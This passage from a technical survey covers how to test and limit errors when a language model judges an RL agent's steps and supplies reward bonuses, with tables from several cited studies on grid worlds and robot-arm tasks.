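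In this study, GPT-4 acted as a judge and a second network converted its preferences into rewards, so the reward used neither option probabilities nor similarity scores. Part of the benefit may have come from the extra mazes, which included cases where the cheese was not in the corner. The prompt also told GPT-4 that the agent's goal was meant to generalise, so the study did not test common sense on its own. The same approach could work with option probabilities if the judge model received the same information.

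### Conditions for help and harm

A common-sense prior is most useful when an environment has many actions that people would agree are pointless. In Crafter, the agent had 260 possible actions, including trying to drink a furnace. A judge model can steer the agent away from most of the pointless ones without knowing the game well. The prior also helps when the task reward omits something most people would take for granted, such as keeping a robot dry, provided the agent encounters situations where it matters.

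A prior is more likely to mislead the agent when the correct action depends on a local exception, such as a trapdoor that opens when the robot lifts a key. Even a larger model cannot infer the trapdoor from a description that leaves it out. Stating the exception in the prompt may be enough if it is a single fact, as with the apple and the bin, but is less likely to be enough if the agent also has to find an unusual order of actions.

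How often the agent can collect the model's bonus matters as much as the judgement behind it. A mistaken bonus of 0.8 that the agent can earn only once may cause a short detour. If the agent can earn the bonus at every step, even a sound judgement can keep it standing beside a closed chest. A frequent task reward limits both kinds of harm because the agent soon learns how much task reward it is missing. Designers are most likely to want a judge model when the task reward is sparse, but the agent may then follow a wrong bonus for a long time before the task reward corrects it.

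The size of the risk for graded option probabilities is uncertain, because only one study in this section, ELLM's Housekeep test, used option probabilities, and it reduced them to "Yes" or "No". A graded reward could make errors smaller when the judge model is unsure, since a probability of 0.55 for "good" gives a bonus of only 0.1. It would help little with the trapped key, because a model with no reason to expect a trapdoor may give the wrong answer a probability of 0.95.

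## Testing the judge model and limiting the damage

When a judge model gives the trapped key a probability of 0.95 for "good", nothing in that number indicates a mistake, so the designer has to look for such mistakes deliberately. This is easiest to do before training, with a set of steps whose correct judgement is already known.

### Scoring steps with known answers

The correct judgements must come from somewhere other than the judge model. In a small grid world, a planning program can calculate the shortest route to the goal from every state, and a step is good if it shortens that route. In a larger environment, the designer can label steps by hand. The designer can also run a competent agent many times from the states before and after a step and compare the average returns.

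In *Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2024) ran a test that other designers can copy. They used KeyRoom, a MiniHack level where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the next room. They took 256 single steps from the play of an agent that moved at random. The agent picked up the key in about a third of these steps, unlocked the door in another third, and did neither in the rest. In each prompt, the researchers showed the game before and after the step, drawn in text characters, and asked whether the step had achieved a subgoal. A person answered the same prompts, and the researchers treated those answers as correct.

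Two measures describe the results. Precision is the share of the model's "achieved" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of achieved subgoals that the model detects. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For an agent, low precision means rewards for steps that achieved nothing, and low recall means no reward for some steps that did achieve a subgoal. The table gives results for the full game screen. In some runs the prompt listed the two subgoals, and in others the model proposed its own. The last row is calculated for a program that always answers "achieved".

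| Judge model | Subgoals | Detected, of 171 | False rewards, of 85 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Given | 85 | 3 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3 70B | Its own | 165 | 66 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Given | 83 | 4 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | Its own | 153 | 59 | 0.80 |
| Mixtral | Given | 124 | 38 | 0.74 |
| Mixtral | Its own | 130 | 52 | 0.74 |
| Always "achieved" | – | 171 | 85 | 0.80 |

When the two Llama models propose their own subgoals, their F1 scores are hardly better than that of a program that ignores the game, though Pignatelli and colleagues describe them as close to human performance. Llama 3 70B's score rose because it output "achieved" far more often, and its false rewards rose from 3 to 66. Some of these may have been for reasonable subgoals, such as finding the stairs, that the person did not count, but the agent would receive the reward either way.

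The format of the description also mattered. When the prompt showed only the 9 × 9 squares around the agent, the F1 score of the smallest model, Gemma 2B, rose from 0 to 0.76, but Llama 3 70B's false rewards rose from 3 to 29. A designer should therefore test the judge model with the exact description format that the agent's training will use.

A balanced test set also makes a judge model look more precise than it will be in training. Suppose an untrained agent achieves 2 subgoals in 1,000 steps. At Llama 3 70B's best rates, the agent would receive about 1 correct reward and 35 false ones, although the model's precision on the test set was 97%.

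The researchers did not train an agent, and the models wrote out their answers, so the study did not test option probabilities. The key and the door also worked as anyone would expect, so a designer who copies the test has to add the steps where common sense fails.

### Separate accuracy for steps that look wrong

Suppose the designer labels 100 steps. The right judgement is obvious in 90 of them and counter-intuitive in the other 10, such as when the agent should leave the trapped key where it is.

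| Kind of step | Steps | Judged correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90 | 89 | 98.9% |
| Counter-intuitive | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| All | 100 | 91 | 91% |

A judge model with an overall accuracy of 91% is only one percentage point better than a model that always gives the obvious answer, which would score 90%. The designer should therefore report accuracy separately for steps where the obvious answer is right and steps where it is wrong.

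A test on ten counter-intuitive steps can reveal a problem, but it is too small to measure the judge model's accuracy on such steps precisely. If the model gets 2 of 10 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. If it gets 10 of 50 right, the range narrows to 10–34%.

Testing a right and a wrong action from the same state also helps, because a judge model can approve the right action and still score the wrong one higher. Recording the probabilities shows how large the mistake is.

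### Replacing names with neutral ones

A wrong judgement can come from a single word. The designer can check for this by replacing meaningful names with neutral ones and scoring the same steps again. For example, the designer changes "The robot picked up the key" to "The robot picked up object A" and updates any rule about the key in the prompt to match. If the log-odds of "good" fall from 2.2 to 0.3, most of the judgement came from the word "key".

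Names also carry useful knowledge, so whether this is a fault depends on how accuracy changes on the labelled steps. If accuracy falls on ordinary steps and rises on counter-intuitive ones, the judge model was relying on names in both cases, and the designer needs to correct particular associations without removing them all.

In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) tested neutral names on two methods in which a language model writes a program that simulates the environment. A planner uses the program to choose actions. The researchers' own method, Pinductor, learns only from what the agent could observe, while POMDP Coder also receives the true state, including the parts hidden from the agent. On five grid-world tasks, neutral names lowered Pinductor's rewards. POMDP Coder lost less, and on some tasks it did better than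 with the original names. The researchers suggest that removing a suggestive name can remove a misleading expectation, but they also say that part of the pattern may be noise, given ten runs per task.

The neutral names did not fully disguise the tasks. The language model's output mentioned MiniGrid, the software behind the tasks, in 48 of 50 Pinductor runs and 35 of 50 POMDP Coder runs. A judge model may likewise recognise a familiar game from its layout or rules, so a small change after renaming does not prove that the judge does not rely on its prior.

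Some parts of the prompt also matter more than others, so it makes sense to change one at a time. On a block-stacking puzzle, Six and colleagues found no clear effect from giving the parts of the program generic names. Replacing the task description with a neutral sentence reduced the share of fully correct programs from 36% to 10%, although they tried this only ten times. These experiments tested how well a model writes simulations, so they are only indirect evidence about how well it judges steps.

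### Reversing the order

Several methods described earlier show the judge model each pair of attempts in both orders and average its answers. In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead discard a pair if the two answers disagree. They asked GPT-4o mini to compare short recordings of a simulated robot arm and trained a reward model on its choices. When they kept the inconsistent pairs as ties, the reward model learned less efficiently.

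The table compares training runs with and without this check. Accuracy means agreement with a program that compared the recordings using the task's own reward.

| Task | Pairs discarded | Accuracy without the check | Accuracy with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 36.7% | 63.1% | 72.3% |
| Open a door | 37.9% | 60.1% | 65.2% |
| Unlock a door | 34.1% | 66.3% | 71.7% |
| Pull a handle | 37.4% | 61.1% | 67.7% |

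The check raised accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, but about three in ten of the remaining answers still disagreed with the task reward. Some of these disagreements may not be real mistakes, because the comparison program always picked a winner, even between two nearly equal attempts.

A judge model's answers can be consistent and still wrong. Let m be the log-odds with which the judge prefers attempt A based on its content, and b the amount added to the log-odds of whichever attempt comes first. The log-odds for A are m + b when A comes first and m − b when it comes second. The two answers agree only if m is further from zero than b, which can happen even when the judge prefers the worse attempt.

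Suppose b is 1. If m is 0.5, the log-odds are 1.5 in one order and −0.5 in the other, so the judge model's choice changes and the program discards the pair. If A is the attempt in which the robot lifts the trapped key, m might be 3. The log-odds are then 4 and 2, so the judge model chooses A both times and the program keeps the answer. Reversing the order therefore removes weak preferences but keeps strong ones, even when they are wrong.

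### Watching the bonus during training

During training, the agent may favour steps that the judge model gets wrong, as ELLM's agent did in Crafter. Tests before training can miss these steps because they cover only the ones the designer chose.

The training program should record the task reward and the bonus separately, so that the designer can plot one against the other. If the average bonus per episode rises from 2 to 9 while the success rate stays at 4%, the designer should read the recent failures with the highest bonuses. Adding up the bonus for each description also helps. If "The robot is at the door with the key" accounts for 60% of the total, the agent is probably just standing there.

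Under potential-based shaping, the designer should plot the average potential instead, because the total bonus for an episode doesn't depend on what the agent does.

Plotting the reward at each step of an episode can reveal mistakes that the total reward doesn't show. Tu and colleagues did this for a recording in which the robot arm pressed a button and then moved away, letting the button spring back. One incomplete version of their method produced an unexpected reward peak at step 146, and another kept the reward high from step 130 to step 145. The full method's rewards followed the task reward more closely.

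A mismatch with the task reward is worth investigating, but it doesn't prove that the judge's rewards are harmful. Tu and colleagues report higher success rates for their full method than for a reward model trained on labels from the task reward, even though their method's rewards matched the task reward less closely. A close match can also mislead. The NetHack agent that hallucinated the Oracle still earned the task reward, so the designer should also read some successful episodes.

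A control agent trained without the bonus shows whether the judge model is helping. Both agents need the same environment, learning algorithm and number of training steps, and each needs several runs because results vary by chance. If the success rate of the agent with the bonus rises from 10% to 30% while the control reaches 45%, the bonus is slowing learning, even though the agent is improving. If neither agent ever succeeds, the designer can compare counts that don't depend on the judge model, such as how many doors each agent has opened.

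### Adding counter-examples

The obvious way to fix a mistake is to state the missing fact in the prompt and add a demonstration of it. A short hint was enough to correct the household robot that kept dropping its apple beside the bin, but that robot's language model chose actions rather than judging them, so hints may not work as well when the model provides rewards.

Results from the block-stacking puzzle used by Six and colleagues suggest that the examples have to include the exception itself. A gripper moves along a row of three columns and stays where it is if told to move past the end. The 780 steps of demonstrations never included such a move, so they fitted both this rule and a wrong one, in which the gripper reappears at the other end. The language model learned the right rule from the demonstrations in eight of ten runs, possibly because it was the more natural guess. The other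 two runs kept the wrong rule through all three test episodes and never solved the puzzle.

Learning from the agent's own play did not reliably correct the mistake. It introduced the wrong rule in three runs that had started with the right one, and only one of those recovered.

Counter-examples are most valuable where a mistake makes the wrong action look best, since some mistakes do little harm. In a task with lava, the programs from five of ten runs treated lava as a wall, although entering it ends the episode. They still earned an average reward of 0.457, compared with 0.514 for the correct programs, because the agent has no reason to walk into lava under either rule. In the puzzle, however, the wrong rule made a useless move look like a shortcut.

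### Training the judge model on outcomes

The designer can also train the judge model on what happened after each step. This could correct mistakes that nobody has noticed, as long as the recorded attempts include situations where those mistakes occur. The evidence is indirect, because the VirtualHome study used known results only to weight the judge model's votes, not to train the model.

The outcome of an attempt is a crude label for its individual steps. If a robot picks up a coin and then falls through the trapdoor under the key, the attempt fails, and a simple rule would label both steps bad. To distinguish the two steps, the judge model needs attempts in which the robot picks up the coin but leaves the key alone. Judge models are often used because success is rare, and in that case there may be too few successful attempts to learn from.

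A planning program gives cleaner labels because it can find the best action in every state. The two studies in the next part trained a language model on such labels. But a planner that can solve the task could also control the robot directly, so this fix is most useful when the designer can plan in a small version of the environment and train the agent in a larger one.

### Less weight for uncertain advice

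Another approach is to trust the language model less when its predictions are uncertain. Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, used this approach for advice about actions and left the reward unchanged. Their agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. To provide the advice, they trained BERT, a language model much smaller than GPT-3, on 21,500 examples of a planner's moves.

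At each step, BERT reads the same description eight times, with a random tenth of its internal units switched off each time. This technique is called Monte Carlo dropout. The program averages the eight sets of action probabilities and calculates their entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread:

$$H = -\sum_a p(a) \log p(a)$$

It then rescales H to run from 0, when all the probability is on one action, to 1, when all actions are equally likely. The agent draws its next action from a mixture of BERT's probabilities and its own:

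$$P_{\text{final}} = (1 - H)\,P_{\text{LLM}} + H\,P_{\text{agent}}$$

The table gives the share of 1,000 training episodes in which each agent reached the goal.

| Agent | 4 × 4 grid | 8 × 8 grid |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| Advice with a weight that falls steadily | 74.9% | 0.1% |
| Advice without Monte Carlo dropout | 94.0% | 72.3% |
| Advice weighted by uncertainty, with dropout | 99.9% | 99.7% |

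These figures are weak evidence of how well the agent learned. The best agent failed only once in 1,000 episodes on the small grid, so it must have succeeded almost from the start. BERT already matched the planner's choice 99.17% of the time, and most of the success probably came from copying the planner. Bhatta and colleagues used a single random seed for all experiments, so the differences may be partly due to chance.

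An earlier study of the same method, *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models* (Shoaeinaeini and Harrison, 2024), found a much smaller benefit from dropout, which raised the total reward over training by less than 2%. When BERT's advice was wrong, its uncertainty was above 50% in 80% of cases on the larger of the study's two grids and in 75% on the smaller one. The remaining 20% to 25% of the wrong advice came with fairly high confidence. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison note that low uncertainty does not guarantee a reliable answer.

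The mixing formula gives such advice great influence. Suppose BERT assigns 0.99 to a wrong action and divides the rest equally among four others. The rescaled entropy is about 0.04. Even if the agent has learned to choose the right action every time, the mixture gives that action a probability below 5% and the wrong one about 95%. The weight depends only on BERT's uncertainty, so repeated failure does not reduce it.

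### Advice that the agent can ignore

The designer can instead give the agent the model's judgement as information, not as a reward. In *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, Jain and Grossmann (2025) added an action suggested by Llama 3 70B to the agent's observations, along with a marker showing whether a suggestion is available at that step. The agent still learns from the task reward alone, so it gets no reward for following bad advice.

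They tested this on three grid-world tasks of increasing difficulty, with a suggestion every five or every ten steps. For comparison, another agent received perfect suggestions from a planner every five steps. The table shows how often each agent succeeded after training.

| Task | No advice | Llama, every 5 steps | Llama, every 10 steps | Planner, every 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
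| Go to a particular door | 74.2% | 75.0% | 74.3% | 96.4% |
| Pick up an object at a described location | 17.2% | 29.5% | 18.9% | 42.1% |

Advice given every five steps clearly helped on the hardest task. On the easiest task, the agent reached 50% success after 120,000 steps with advice, instead of 1.08 million. In a hand-checked sample of 30 suggestions, 73% were the best action available. The imperfect advice did not lower the final success rate on any task, which is consistent with the agent learning to ignore it where it doesn't help.

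However, the gains were fragile. Success on the hardest task fell from 29.5% to 20.4% when the agent also received the text of its instructions. Even with perfect advice, the agent failed that task more than half the time, because it still had to learn from a sparse reward that the advice was worth following.

Jain and Grossmann did not test systematically wrong advice, such as always suggesting the trapped key. In principle, the agent could learn to ignore suggestions about keys and follow the rest, since it observes both the key and the suggestion, but only if it sometimes reached the goal without the key. A designer with a judge model could likewise add the option probabilities to the agent's observation in place of a suggested action.

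### When the judge model is confident and wrong

Weighting the bonus by one minus the rescaled entropy, as in the mixing formula, leaves most of a harmful bonus when the judge model is confident. Suppose the model gives lifting the trapped key probabilities of 0.95 for "good" and 0.05 for "bad", however the designer words the prompt. With values of 1 and −1, the bonus is 0.90, and the weighting reduces it to 0.64. A bonus of 0.20, from probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, would fall to less than 0.01.

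| Repair | Effect on this mistake |
|---|---|
| Discarding answers that change with the order | None, because the answer stays the same |
| Less weight for uncertain answers | Small |
| Combining several prompts | None if every prompt produces the same mistake |
| Contextual calibration | With two options, the wrong action keeps its higher rank |
| Fading the bonus | Stops the wrong reward, perhaps after the agent has stopped exploring |
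| Potential-based shaping | Keeps the best policy unchanged, but the agent may take long to find it |
| Advice as an observation | No reward for the mistake, and the agent can learn to ignore it if it sometimes succeeds |
| Counter-examples in the prompt | Can correct it if they cover the case and the judge model follows them |
| Training on outcomes | Can correct it if the recorded attempts include the case |

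Every repair that can correct the judgement adds information the judge model lacked. If none of these repairs works, the designer can stop using the judge model for the steps it gets wrong. If the labelled steps show that it is unreliable only about keys, the program can give no bonus for any step that involves a key. With potential-based shaping, the program should instead give a state the same potential whether or not the robot holds the key, so that the bonuses still cancel. The agent then has to learn about keys from the task reward, as it would without a judge model.
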